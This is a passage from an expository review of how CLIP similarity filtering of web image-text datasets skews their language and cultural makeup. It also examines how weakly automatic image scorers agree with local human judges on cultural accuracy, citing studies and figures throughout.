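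The program downloads the pictures and drops duplicates. DataComp's version also uses classifiers to filter out sexual content, and LAION's drops very short texts and pictures of extreme size. The CLIP filter comes last. For LAION-2B-en, LAION's English collection, it keeps pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.28. For DataComp, it keeps the top 30% of pairs, which are those above 0.243 with ViT-L/14.

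These collections are still in use. The 2026 textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* calls the LAION family the most common data source for open versions of CLIP, and *CuRe* notes that many popular image generators were also trained on LAION-2B.

### The audit

Hong and colleagues ran DataComp's filter on the smallest version of its pool, 12.8 million pairs, and recorded the pass rate (the share of pairs that survive) for different groups. The overall rate was 30% by design. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English text, and those passed at a rate of 48%. The rate for all other languages together follows from these numbers:

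(0.30 − 0.355 × 0.48) / 0.645 ≈ 0.20

An English pair was more than twice as likely to pass the filter as a non-English one, and the English share of the collection rose from 35.5% to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates after English. Languages that were rarer in the pool tended to have lower pass rates, a clear case of exclusion amplification. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern for gender. Among pictures with a single face, a face detector labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

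The rates for individual languages are rough, because software often misidentifies the language of a short caption. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which a detector labels "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese and a Romanian advertisement for a bed as Catalan. Hong and colleagues used different software, but on the same kind of text. Such errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between English and everything else.

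Hong and colleagues also found that, among web domains with at least 10,000 pairs, those with the highest pass rates belonged mainly to Western countries and those with the lowest mostly to non-Western ones. The countries where websites were hosted showed the same pattern, though a site can be hosted far from its readers. Pairs from American and British news sites passed more often than pairs from news sites elsewhere.

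The audit shows that the filter makes the collection more Western in its language and sources. None of these measures cover what the pictures depict, so the audit doesn't show whether the scenes become more Western to the same degree.

### Captions or pictures?

When Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis on English text alone, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank. Some non-Western countries now had high pass rates, although many still had low ones. This smaller gap is the relevant one for a generator trained on LAION-2B-en, which contains only English captions. The developers excluded Japanese and Swahili captions by using only English ones, so filtering by CLIP's cosine similarity could add to the loss only by removing English pairs.

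Hong and colleagues also criticize LAION's collection in other languages, arguing that LAION filtered it with a CLIP model trained on English text. But LAION's team scored those image-text pairs with a multilingual version of CLIP and used a lower threshold, so the audit's pass rates may not apply to this collection.

The results for faces don't fit a simple preference for the West either. Hong and colleagues grouped single-face pictures by comparing them, in CLIP's vector space, with photographs of 597 people who had stated their race. Faces grouped as Black passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian. The White group made up 66.8% of the faces but had the second-lowest pass rate, which is the reverse of exclusion amplification. This is weak evidence about culture, though, because a face grouped as Black could belong to an American athlete in an American newspaper.

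Some combinations of words look more like stereotyping. Texts that mentioned both "European" and "Christian" passed the filter relatively often, while texts that mentioned both "Asian" and "Christian" passed relatively seldom. Texts with Asian or Latino keywords passed more often when they also included words for women than when they included words for men. Hong and colleagues included any combination with at least ten image-text pairs, so some of these rates may be based on very few examples.

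The audit also gives some support to the rival explanation that websites differ in how carefully they caption their pictures. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Stock agencies have good reason to write literal, accurate captions, because their customers find pictures by searching. If more of these agencies are based in New York and London than in Dhaka, even a fair scorer would pass more pairs from the United States and Britain.

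Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment that separates some of these causes. They machine-translated all the captions in a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs into English and filtered the pool again. Their filter was a publicly available network of the same type as CLIP, trained specifically to select data. About 40 million of the captions were English originally, and the pass rates in this table follow from the counts that Nguyen and colleagues report for the top 30%:

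| Captions used for filtering | Pairs with English captions | Pairs with other captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 51% | 20% |
| Translated into English | 39% | 26% |

The first row closely matches what Hong and colleagues found with OpenAI's CLIP. Translation reduced the gap from about 30 points to about 12 for the same pictures, so most of the gap seems to come from the filter handling other languages poorly.

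The remaining 12 points could come from unfamiliar pictures, careless alt text or bad translations. To check the translations, Nguyen and colleagues translated captions back into the original language and scored how closely they matched the originals, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. Bengali scored 0.88, Latvian scored 0.23, and Karachay-Balkar, a language of the Caucasus, scored almost zero. So for some languages, translation replaced captions the filter couldn't process with ones that no longer described the picture.

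### What models lose with an English-only filter

A change in the training data matters in practice if it makes models trained on that data worse at something. The evidence on whether this happens comes from models like CLIP, not from image generators.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models, which are close relatives of CLIP, on three versions of a large Google collection. One version kept only pairs with English captions, one kept pairs in all languages, and one kept all pairs but translated the captions into English. Each model saw 10 billion pairs, and they trained three models per version to measure chance variation. They filtered by language rather than by CLIP's cosine, but the audit showed that CLIP filtering partly acts as a language filter.

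| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Naming household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Naming everyday objects in six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Naming concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
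| Telling the country of a GeoDE picture after 10 examples per country | 16.4% | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding a picture's caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only models did worst on all five international tests and best on ImageNet and COCO. They sometimes mistook a foreign landmark for a similar one in an English-speaking country, for instance the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto.

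The loss varied greatly by task. It was small for everyday objects, as one would expect if CLIP-type models recognise objects well, and largest for landmarks and country-guessing. Pouget and colleagues propose country-guessing as a measure of cultural diversity. It shows whether a model's vectors retain local differences, but a model could tell Ghana from Kenya by road signs without having learned anything about either country's weddings.

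The loss also fell unevenly across groups. On household objects, the English-only models were right 29.9% of the time for homes with a monthly income under $200 and 62.4% for the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. Without the language filter, results improved for concepts chosen by Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin speakers but hardly changed for those chosen by Tamil and Swahili speakers.

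### What models lose with a similarity filter

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the CLIP filter itself in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They made three English-only sets of 5 billion image-text pairs each from 100 billion web pairs. They selected the first set with CLIP, the second with a filter they had trained on their multilingual web data to recognise matching pairs, and the third at random. They then trained the same kind of model on each set.

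The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on Western-centred tests, but both filtered sets did worse than the random sample on other tests, particularly those of cultural diversity. All three sets had only English captions, so CLIP's poorer performance in other languages can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that similarity filtering worsens results on some tests for reasons other than caption language.

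A filter trained on multilingual pairs did similar damage, which is evidence that OpenAI's choice of training data is not the only cause. Filtering for a close match may harm rare subjects in general. A filter is trained on thousands of pictures captioned "stove" and perhaps a handful captioned "yalı" (a type of Turkish waterside house), so it will probably give a correctly captioned yalı a lower match score. But rich countries dominate the web data, so a filter trained on that data could have picked up its own regional bias.

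The filter in this experiment was strict. About 35 billion of the 100 billion pairs came from English pages, and the filter kept 5 billion of those, or roughly one in seven, compared with nearly one in two in DataComp. A looser threshold might do less harm.

The study mainly measured the effect of more data, and its results help explain why discarding pairs would hurt some subjects more than others. Wang and colleagues trained models on unfiltered collections of 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, using the same amount of computation. With the larger collection, their largest model's error rate fell only from 25.6% to 24.9% on ImageNet, but from 59.1% to 53.7% on identifying which country a Dollar Street picture came from. Ten billion pairs already include many pictures of cats and cars, but a local dish that appears once in every 50 million pairs appears only 200 times, and a filter that keeps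 a tenth of those leaves 20.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Pouget and colleagues found that training on worldwide data improved results on the international tests but worsened them on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues found no such trade-off. They trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections from their pool, each for 128 million training examples, and set each filter's strictness to give the best average result. GeoDE accuracy here is for the region where the model did worst.

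| Training pairs | Number of pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average over 38 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% | 0.327 |
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% | 0.350 |
| The same pairs, then translated | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% | 0.331 |
| Translated captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% | 0.359 |
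| Second and fourth sets together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% | 0.361 |

Translating captions after filtering made the model worse. The gain came from filtering again after translation, which replaced about a third of the pictures. The gain was smaller with OpenAI's CLIP as the filter: ImageNet accuracy was 29.2% with translated captions and 27.3% with the original ones.

The results most likely disagree because the teams had different amounts of English data. The English-only model of Nguyen and colleagues went through its 16 million pairs eight times, so new pairs in any language were valuable. Google's collection is so large that English pairs were never scarce, and every non-English pair replaced an English one that would have been more useful for ImageNet. Noise may also matter. When Pouget and colleagues repeated their comparison on data that had passed a similarity filter, worldwide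 data lowered the ImageNet score by 0.6 points instead of 2.1, and raised the landmark score by 2.5 points instead of 5.6. However, those models trained on a tenth as many pairs, so the two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable.

Nguyen and colleagues found that, at the same filtering strictness, translation before filtering raised GeoDE accuracy by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 for Africa, the largest gain. This regional pattern is puzzling because African languages supplied little of the training set, and translation brought in more pairs in European languages than in African ones. Europe had the second-largest gain. Part of the improvement may reflect a better model overall, with the most room to improve in regions where it had been weakest.

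The translated captions were useful too. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pictures but replaced these captions with machine-written ones, ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3% and GeoDE accuracy from 70.9% to 69.6%. The captioning model had seen little multilingual data, so it may have described foreign pictures badly. A developer who restores foreign pictures but captions them with such a model may recover only part of what the filter removed.

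### Why ImageNet and COCO hide the loss

According to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite, 53% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Great Britain. COCO's geographic spread is nearly the same as ImageNet's, as Pouget and colleagues point out. Suppose that 90% of a test's pictures are Western, and that a filter raises accuracy by 3 points on those and lowers it by 5 points on the rest. The test then reports an improvement:

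0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 points

Averaging over many tests also hides the loss. DataComp's 38 tests include GeoDE and Dollar Street, but a filter that lowered both scores by 5 points would lower the average by only about a quarter of a point. The CLIP threshold raised the average by 9 points with 1.28 billion pairs, so anyone who chose a filter by its average would accept the loss without noticing it.

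Multilingual tests aren't a reliable safeguard either. Crossmodal-3600 has pictures from 36 language regions, with captions by native speakers. But Pouget and colleagues found no significant differences between their three types of model on it when they used English captions or English translations. They looked through the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

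Pouget and colleagues recommend training on worldwide data first and on English data at the end. A model that spent half its training on each scored 70.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the English-only average, and 45.3% on landmarks, 1.4 points above the English-only average. They also argue that adding worldwide data later can't make up for starting with English data only, but their results are less clear on this. A model that saw English data for the first two thirds of its training and worldwide data for the last third reached 49.2% on landmarks, almost the same as with worldwide data throughout, though only 68.4% on ImageNet. Late exposure to worldwide data seems to recover most of the lost accuracy, at least on landmarks.

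### Choosing pairs without CLIP

CLIP filtering is still used partly because it is hard to beat on standard benchmarks. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested selecting image-text pairs by how informative their texts were, and found that selecting them by CLIPScore worked better.

The most ambitious alternative drops the similarity check altogether. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, start from lists of words and article titles, drawn mainly from Wikipedia in 329 languages. A program identifies the language of each caption and looks for entries from that language's list. Common entries are then thinned out. If *count* captions in a language contain an entry, the probability of sampling a pair through that entry is

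min(1, t / count)

For English, t is 170,000, so an entry with 1.7 million matches is sampled at 10%, while every pair that matches an entry with 17,000 is kept. The rarest subjects have the highest pass rate, which is roughly the opposite of exclusion amplification. Each language has its own t, set so that 6% of all matches belong to rare entries, as in English. With a single t, a language with few web pages would keep nearly all its pictures of common things, and they would crowd out the rare ones.

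The resulting model also did better in English. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.5% with English data to 81.3% with worldwide data, and Chuang and colleagues also report better recognition of places. The improvement in English held only for a large model. According to slides for *MetaCLIP 2*, the collection has 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them English, and models up to the size of OpenAI's largest CLIP still lost accuracy in English when trained on it. The comparison is between English and worldwide data, neither filtered with CLIP, so it shows that developers can do without the filter but not what they lose by using it. The method also inherits Wikipedia's gaps and never checks whether a caption describes its picture.

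Smaller projects still check whether pictures match their text, but their checks draw on more cultural knowledge. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) describes a training set of pictures with questions and answers in many languages. A vision-language model checks whether each picture shows the right thing and fits the cultural context, and different models are used for different regions and languages according to their strengths. *CultureCLIP* (2025) starts from a list covering 229 countries and eight areas of life, such as food and festivals, and creates synthetic pictures for them. Its filter scores authenticity, consistency with the concept and cultural fidelity from 1 to 5, with instructions to reject doubtful cases. Rejecting these cases could bring back the bias toward Western images, because a model's judgments will tend to be least certain for the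 cultures least represented in its training data.

Machine-written captions should remove the language penalty, but they can leave out local terms. In *BlendFusion*, for example, a vision-language model describes each picture before the optional CLIP filter runs, so CLIP scores fluent English captions whatever country the pictures come from. A caption that calls a yalı "a wooden house by the water" would pass easily, but a generator trained on it would not learn the word "yalı".

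### No test on image generators

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that trains the same image generator with and without CLIP filtering and compares how well the two versions depict different cultures. Comparisons of existing generators can't replace one. *DIG In* (2023) measured geographic diversity in the output of five generators, but they differed in much more than filtering. One was trained on about 2 billion public images and then fine-tuned on attractive ones, another was trained on about 5 billion images without explicit material, and a third was trained on images without people.

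The results for encoders may not carry over to other models. Wang and colleagues put their encoders into a model that answers questions about pictures and found no consistent benefit from using 100 billion training pairs instead of 10 billion, although most of their tests weren't about culture. Image generators also need accurate captions more than encoders do. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 web pairs that mention kente, 300 show the cloth and the rest show logos, shop fronts or unrelated clothes. A filter that keeps 150 pairs, 120 of them correct, discards 180 good examples but raises the share of good ones from 30% to 80%. It is hard to guess whether a generator would draw kente better after training on the full set or the filtered one.

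A direct test is feasible at a modest scale because DataComp's pools are public. A team could draw three sets of equal size from one pool: a random sample, the image-text pairs with the highest CLIP cosines overall, and the pairs with the highest cosines within each language. The team could then train one generator on each set, with no aesthetic filter, and ask people from the cultures named in the prompts to compare the pictures. If the second generator did worse than the third, the cause would be the single threshold for all languages. If both did worse than the first, the cause would be filtering by similarity itself.

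## How far the scores agree with people from the cultures shown

People who know a culture can tell when a picture gets it wrong, so comparing a score with their ratings is a direct way to check it. Researchers in four recent studies collected ratings from judges in the regions shown. They asked different questions, and how well a score agrees with the judges depends a good deal on the question.

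### The questions the judges answered

The largest set of ratings comes from *CULTURALFRAMES*, by Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025). They used a language model to turn descriptions from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that explains the customs of migrant communities, into short prompts about greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and festivals. They kept a prompt only if at least two of three local people recognised the scene, which left 983 prompts across Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Four generators produced 3,637 pictures, and three people from the relevant country rated each one, for a total of 10,911 ratings. The 390 raters were nationals who had spent most of their childhood in the country, and all those outside the Chinese group still lived there.

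The judges first rated how well a picture matched its prompt, giving 0 for a poor match, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a good one. They had to consider what the prompt implies as well as what it states. For example, "People offering flowers to Saraswati statue" states that there are people, flowers and a statue of a Hindu goddess. It implies suitable clothes, a temple or home altar, and a statue with the goddess's usual features, such as a stringed instrument called a veena. The judges also flagged stereotypes, rated visual quality and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

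The judges gave less than full marks for prompt match in 44% of ratings, a figure that includes partial matches. They found a fault in something the prompt stated in about 30% of all ratings and in something it implied in about 22%, with some overlap. One picture showed a Chinese family celebrating New Year with steamed buns instead of dumplings. Another was meant to show a couple receiving their parents' blessing, but the parents were missing.

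*CuRe* covers 300 named artefacts from 64 countries, including dishes, hats, bridges, festivals and famous people. For each artefact and each of three generators, three people with the nationality of its country answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

- How similar is the picture to four real photographs? (The judges did not yet know the artefact's name.)
- How likely can the item in the picture be found in your country?
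- How likely is it that the picture shows the named artefact?

The question about the country needs local knowledge, whereas an observant outsider could answer the one about photographs. But people interpreted the question about the country in different ways. When asked for a Hardangerbunad (a traditional Norwegian costume), one generator produced a landscape with mountains and fjords. Two Norwegian judges noticed that there was no costume. One gave the picture 1 out of 5, while the other gave it 5 because such landscapes are part of Norwegian heritage.

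In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025), three judges from each of ten countries rated generated pictures of their own country's landmarks, clothes and food. They rated how closely each picture resembled three real photographs, how well it matched its description and how realistic it looked. For *CultureScore*, 45 residents of nine countries each watched three sets of three videos and ranked the videos in each set by cultural faithfulness. The prompts came from Nayak and colleagues' collection.

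### Weak correlations

This table gives the rank correlation between each scorer and the judges. The ranges for *CuRe* cover its three generators. *CuRe* computed the matches with names, types and countries using SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP.

| Study | What the judges rated | Scorer | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nayak and colleagues | match with the prompt | CLIPScore and HPSv2 | each below 0.30 |
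| Nayak and colleagues | match with the prompt | another local judge | 0.38 |
| Nayak and colleagues | overall score | CLIPScore and HPSv2 | each below 0.28 |
| Nayak and colleagues | overall score | another local judge | 0.42 |
| *CuRe* | likely to be found in the country | match with the artefact's name | 0.18 to 0.24 |
| *CuRe* | likely to be found in the country | match with the country | 0.07 to 0.20 |
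| *CuRe* | likely to be found in the country | match with the type of artefact and the country | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| *CuRe* | likely to be found in the country | PickScore | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| *CuRe* | likely to be found in the country | HPSv2 | 0.18 to 0.24 |
| *CuRe* | likely to be found in the country | resemblance to real photographs | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| *CuRe* | similarity to real photographs | match with the artefact's name | 0.35 to 0.44 |
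| *CuRe* | similarity to real photographs | match with the country | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| *CuRe* | similarity to real photographs | PickScore | 0.34 to 0.45 |
| *CuRe* | similarity to real photographs | HPSv2 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| *CultureScore* | cultural faithfulness of videos | CLIPScore on video frames | −0.22 |

If ratings and scores roughly follow bell curves, a scorer with a rank correlation of 0.20 puts two random pictures in the same order as the judges about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.07 corresponds to 52%, and the 0.38 between two local judges corresponds to 63%.

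Of the automatic scorers tested by Nayak and colleagues, a vision-language judge agreed best with people on prompt match, at 0.31. CLIPScore did poorly on every question. HPSv2 did relatively well on visual quality, where all the scorers were weak, but it predicted the overall score poorly.

Training on human choices gave the preference scorers little advantage over simply matching the picture to the artefact's name. Nayak and colleagues suggest that HPSv2 learned from too narrow a range of people and prompts. General preference may also be a poor guide to cultural fit. On a public leaderboard where visitors pick the better of two pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large led the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 441 points, which corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons. Yet when local judges in *CuRe* rated how likely the items in the two models' pictures were to be found in the country,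 the newer model scored only slightly higher, at 2.99 out of 5 against 2.72. The two results aren't fully comparable, because leaderboard prompts are detailed and the judges saw pictures generated from a name alone.

Nayak and colleagues also conclude that their judges cared more about the prompt than about looks, unlike the users whose choices were used to train PickScore. The overall score correlated more strongly with prompt match (0.68) than with visual quality (0.45). But the instruction for the overall score included the question "how well do you think the image reflects the prompt?", so its wording partly explains this result.

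### A scorer trained on local ratings

Bayramli and colleagues used their judges' ratings to train a scorer of their own. It compares a generated picture with real photographs of the same artefact, so it never reads the prompt. Training used pairs of pictures and this penalty for each pair:

matching pair: w × d²

non-matching pair: w × max(0, m − d)²

Here d is the distance between the two pictures' vectors and m is the minimum distance for pairs that don't match. A generated picture and a photograph of the same artefact counted as a match if the judges' average similarity rating was 3 or more. The weight w was the judges' rating rescaled to between 0 and 1.

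This weighting gives the least weight to pictures with the lowest possible rating, even though they are the clearest examples of a mismatch, so the scorer learns least from the worst failures. Bayramli and colleagues present their scorer as a promising way to capture cultural nuance better than existing similarity measures. It can be used only for subjects for which someone has already collected good photographs, which rules out most prompts people type.

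### Names, countries and a Ghanaian dumpling

The most informative result in *CuRe* is the difference between matching a name and matching a country. One example is banku, a type of dumpling from Ghana. Given only the name, a generator drew a bank. Given "Banku, from Ghana", it drew a man. It drew dumplings only when the prompt also said that banku is a type of dumpling, and a person who identified as Ghanaian still thought they looked generic.

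A scorer that compares a picture with "An image of banku", a Ghanaian dish, has a fair chance of giving a low score to a picture of a bank if it has learned the word. It is much less likely to distinguish banku from a generic dumpling. A scorer that compares the picture with "An image from Ghana" may not even give a low score to a picture of a Ghanaian man, because that picture does look like an image from Ghana.

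The same mistake occurred with jalangkote, an Indonesian pastry that one generator drew as a stone building. The building scored 0.112 against the sentence "This image is culturally relevant to [country]". A picture of bangles that local judges had given full marks scored only 0.060 against the sentence for its own country. Across all 300 artefacts, scores for this sentence had a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.13 with the judges' ratings, so the more explicit wording did no better than "An image from Ghana".

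Naming both the type of artefact and the country, as in "An image of a dumpling from Ghana", worked about as well as the artefact's own name. Most of the information seems to come from the type, which alone gave correlations of 0.17 to 0.20. With 300 artefacts, chance shifts a correlation by about 0.06 either way, so the small gaps between these versions mean little. The weakness of country names is more certain because it recurs across scorers. When the researchers used OpenAI's original CLIP to repeat the test on one generator's pictures, the correlation with the judges' similarity ratings was 0.39 for the artefact's name and 0.09 for the country.

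This agrees with the earlier results of Basu and colleagues for countries, and of Hall and colleagues for objects and regions.

### What an easy test conceals

The correlations for names may still overstate how well the scorers recognise cultural detail. For the questions about the country and the name, the judges in *CuRe* rated pictures from prompts that contained only the artefact's name. Many of these pictures showed something entirely different, like the bank or the stone building. A scorer can reach considerable agreement with the judges by giving such pictures low scores, even if it can't recognise cultural detail.

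Scores can also agree with people's judgments because some artefacts are better known than others. Generators are trained on many pictures of spaghetti and few of banku, so they draw spaghetti better, and a scorer trained on similar web data also responds more strongly to the word "spaghetti". Picture quality and score then both rise with how common the name is. The researchers counted how often each artefact's name occurs in the captions that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on. For food, this count had a correlation of 0.59 with judges' confidence that the picture showed the named dish. The correlation was 0.40 for celebrations and 0.10 or less for art and architecture.

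For food, a word count predicted the judges' answers better than the name match did over the whole collection (0.34 for the same generator and question), even though a word count contains no information about any particular picture. Agreement of this kind can't help a developer choose between two pictures of banku. For that, the developer needs a scorer that agrees with local judges about pictures for the same prompt. The data from Nayak and colleagues could be used to test scorers for this, since they include up to four pictures per prompt.

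Even a perfect scorer would help little if every candidate image had the same fault. Nayak and colleagues took 20 prompts where judges had found a cultural mistake and examined four images per prompt from one generator. For every prompt, at least three of the four images repeated the mistake. None of the four images of a Polish spring ritual contained the Marzanna, the doll that children float down a river to end winter.

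### How much agreement is possible

Judges from the same country often disagree with one another, so no scorer can match all of them. Nayak and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha compares the observed disagreement, between judges who rated the same picture, with the expected disagreement, between ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. It is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.32 for prompt match, 0.28 for visual quality and 0.36 for the overall score, so the disagreement between two judges of the same picture was about two thirds of that between two random ratings.

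People sometimes treat the correlation between two judges as the highest a scorer could reach. In fact the limit is higher, because the second judge has personal quirks as well. Suppose each rating is a shared local opinion plus an independent personal deviation, and r is the correlation between two judges. A scorer that reproduced the shared opinion exactly would have this correlation with a single judge:

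√r = √0.38 ≈ 0.62

If the scorer's target is the average of n judges, some of the personal deviations cancel out and the limit rises. With three judges it is

√( n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r) ) = √(1.14 / 1.76) ≈ 0.80

These formulas are approximate for rank correlations and for a three-step scale, but disagreement among judges still can't explain CLIPScore's poor result. Its correlation of under 0.30 is less than half of what an ideal scorer could reach, even by the lower limit. A scorer can also exceed the human benchmark, as PickScore did in predicting its own users' choices.

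The limit may be lower in *CuRe* because the question about the country was open to interpretation. A scorer that compared the pictures with real photographs of the artefact had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.27 with the answers to that question, but 0.44 to 0.51 with the answers about similarity. If real photographs help so little, CLIP can't be the only reason for the low correlations for the name match.

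The judges in *CuRe* also ranked the four photographs by how closely they resembled the generated picture. Two judges agreed on the order of about 78% of the pairs of photographs, and a judge and an image encoder agreed on about 75%. Random rankings would agree on half. So image encoders compare pictures almost as people do, as Hall and colleagues also found.

### What the judges disagree about

Some of the disagreement reflects how judges use the rating scale and has little to do with culture. When a generator drew a porridge feast for China's Laba Festival, two judges objected that it wasn't Laba porridge, which one of them said needs at least eight ingredients. Yet one gave the picture 0 and the other 0.5. Asking people to choose between two pictures would remove much of this noise.

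In other cases, judges notice different faults. For a picture of a Brazilian family sharing fish on Good Friday, one judge objected that the fish looked raw and another that the family looked Asian. Both complaints could be correct, and an average of several judges' ratings would reflect both.

Differences between groups of judges are harder to average away. Judges aged 45 or over gave a mean rating of 0.68 for prompt match, compared with 0.75 for those aged 18 to 24, while random splits of the judges differed by about 0.01. In Chile the age gap was much wider (0.45 against 0.77), though few Chilean judges can have been over 45, since their average age was 31. Chilean women also gave higher ratings than Chilean men (0.80 against 0.68). These gaps support the view that no single score suits everyone, but they don't show whether the groups would rank the same pictures differently, since older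 judges may just be stricter.

Low agreement can also come from a study's design. Nayak and colleagues report that agreement between judges in the survey by Bayramli and colleagues was between 0.07 and 0.17 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 also means chance agreement. In that survey, each judge saw a picture from a randomly chosen generator, so two judges rating the same landmark may have seen different pictures.

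Judges don't always know their own country's culture well. Given the title of a work of art, *Zwölf Glaubensartikel*, a generator drew a forest. The judges didn't know the work and gave the forest an average of 4.7 out of 5 because such vegetation grows in their country. *CuRe* also ran its survey only in English on an online work platform, which leaves out many of the people who know local crafts and ceremonies best.

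### Missing the details or preferring the West

A low correlation shows that a scorer often disagrees with local people, but not in which direction it errs. A preference for Western pictures and blindness to cultural errors can produce the same number. Suppose people rank six pictures from worst to best, and the pictures alternate between Iran and Germany:

| People's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
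| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country shown | Germany | Iran | Germany | Iran | Germany | Iran |
| Scorer's rank | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

This invented scorer puts each country's pictures in the right order, but ranks all the German ones above all the Iranian ones. The squared rank differences add up to 28, so rho is 1 − 168/210 = 0.2. A scorer that favors neither country but tracks quality only weakly could also get 0.2. Subtracting a suitable constant for each country would fully correct the first scorer but would not help the second.

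The judges' comments suggest that CLIPScore misses things people notice, which would explain at least part of the disagreement. Nearly half of the imperfect ratings that Nayak and colleagues collected involved something the prompt didn't mention, so CLIPScore had no words to check it against. For a Hindu wedding, that could be the sacred fire or the priest. Many complaints about things the prompt did mention also required cultural knowledge. Judges often marked words such as "Iranian" or "Brazilian" as wrong because the picture contained nothing specific to the country, and CLIP-like models are worst at matching pictures to countries.

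A scorer that checks only what the prompt states could still harm some countries more than others. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned something the prompt stated. In Japan and Iran only about a third did, and most of the rest concerned missing rituals, clothes or settings. Such a scorer would therefore catch a larger share of the faults that matter to Germans than of those that matter to Japanese people, even if it had no bias toward German-looking pictures.

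A scorer could favour stereotyped pictures with little effect on these correlations, so that bias would be hard to detect from them. Judges flagged stereotypes in 10% to 16% of each generator's pictures, and a flag had a correlation of only −0.21 with the overall score. Local people often gave stereotyped pictures decent scores.

One generator drew São Paulo's *blocos*, or carnival street parties, with lavish costumes. The picture got 1 out of 5, and a Brazilian judge explained that real costumes there are less extravagant and usually humorous, made on a very low budget. But automatic measures of how closely the picture resembled real photographs, and carnivals in general, were high for a picture rated so low.

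The negative correlation in *CultureScore* would be the strongest sign that a scorer ranks the wrong pictures higher, if it were reliable. The p-value of 0.06 suggests a sample of about 70 videos, which would put rho plausibly between about −0.43 and 0.01. Only three generators made the videos, so a high CLIPScore for one unpopular generator could produce the whole correlation. Video is also an unfair test of a score designed for still pictures, since a single frame of a namaste may show neither the folded hands nor the bow.

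### Agreement within each country

Researchers would need to compare scores with human ratings country by country to tell whether the scores favor Western cultures or are insensitive to cultural differences. Nayak and colleagues report one correlation for all ten countries together, and the correlations in *CuRe* combine all 64. In *CultureScore*, the judges saw only nine videos per country, too few for a separate figure. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how closely CLIPScore agrees with local judges for Germany and for Iran.

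Some of these studies report average ratings by country, but those averages can't replace a measure of how well the scores agree with people from each country. In *CuRe*, local judges gave pictures for India a mean rating of 3.91 and pictures for Costa Rica 1.44, but the study covered fewer than five artefacts per country on average, so one bad picture can change a country's mean a great deal. *CuRe* also found that, outside North America, its measures of resemblance didn't follow the national ratings.

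Bayramli and colleagues ranked their ten countries by how closely local judges thought the generated pictures resembled real photographs. South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and Mexico were mostly in the top half, and Azerbaijan and Ethiopia mostly in the bottom half. But China came last in all three categories with one generator, and Azerbaijan came first for architecture with another. Each country had three judges, so a strict group could lower its rank. Still, if the broad pattern is right, a fair scorer should give generated pictures of Ethiopia lower average scores, because the generators make worse pictures of it.

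A fairer comparison would fit a formula such as

score = a + b × local rating + c(country)

The term c(country) would measure any cultural penalty, and a separate rank correlation for each country would show any blindness. These correlations would have to be corrected for how much the local judges agree, since alpha for prompt match ranged from 0.24 in one country to 0.42 in another. By the square-root rule, an ideal scorer would have a correlation of about 0.49 with a single judge in the first country and 0.65 in the second. Without the correction, a difference in agreement among judges could look like bias in the scorer. The formula also assumes that judges in different countries use the scale the same way, so a few people who know both cultures would have to rate pictures from each.

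The existing ratings from Nayak and colleagues are enough for a first attempt. They cover about 360 pictures per country, so a difference of roughly 0.15 between two countries' correlations would be detectable. They could also be used to test the explanation that HPSv2 was trained on ratings from too narrow a group. The contractors who gave those ratings probably lived in China, so if raters' background matters, HPSv2 should agree better with the Chinese judges than with the others.

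## How a benchmark score can hide or reinforce a cultural default

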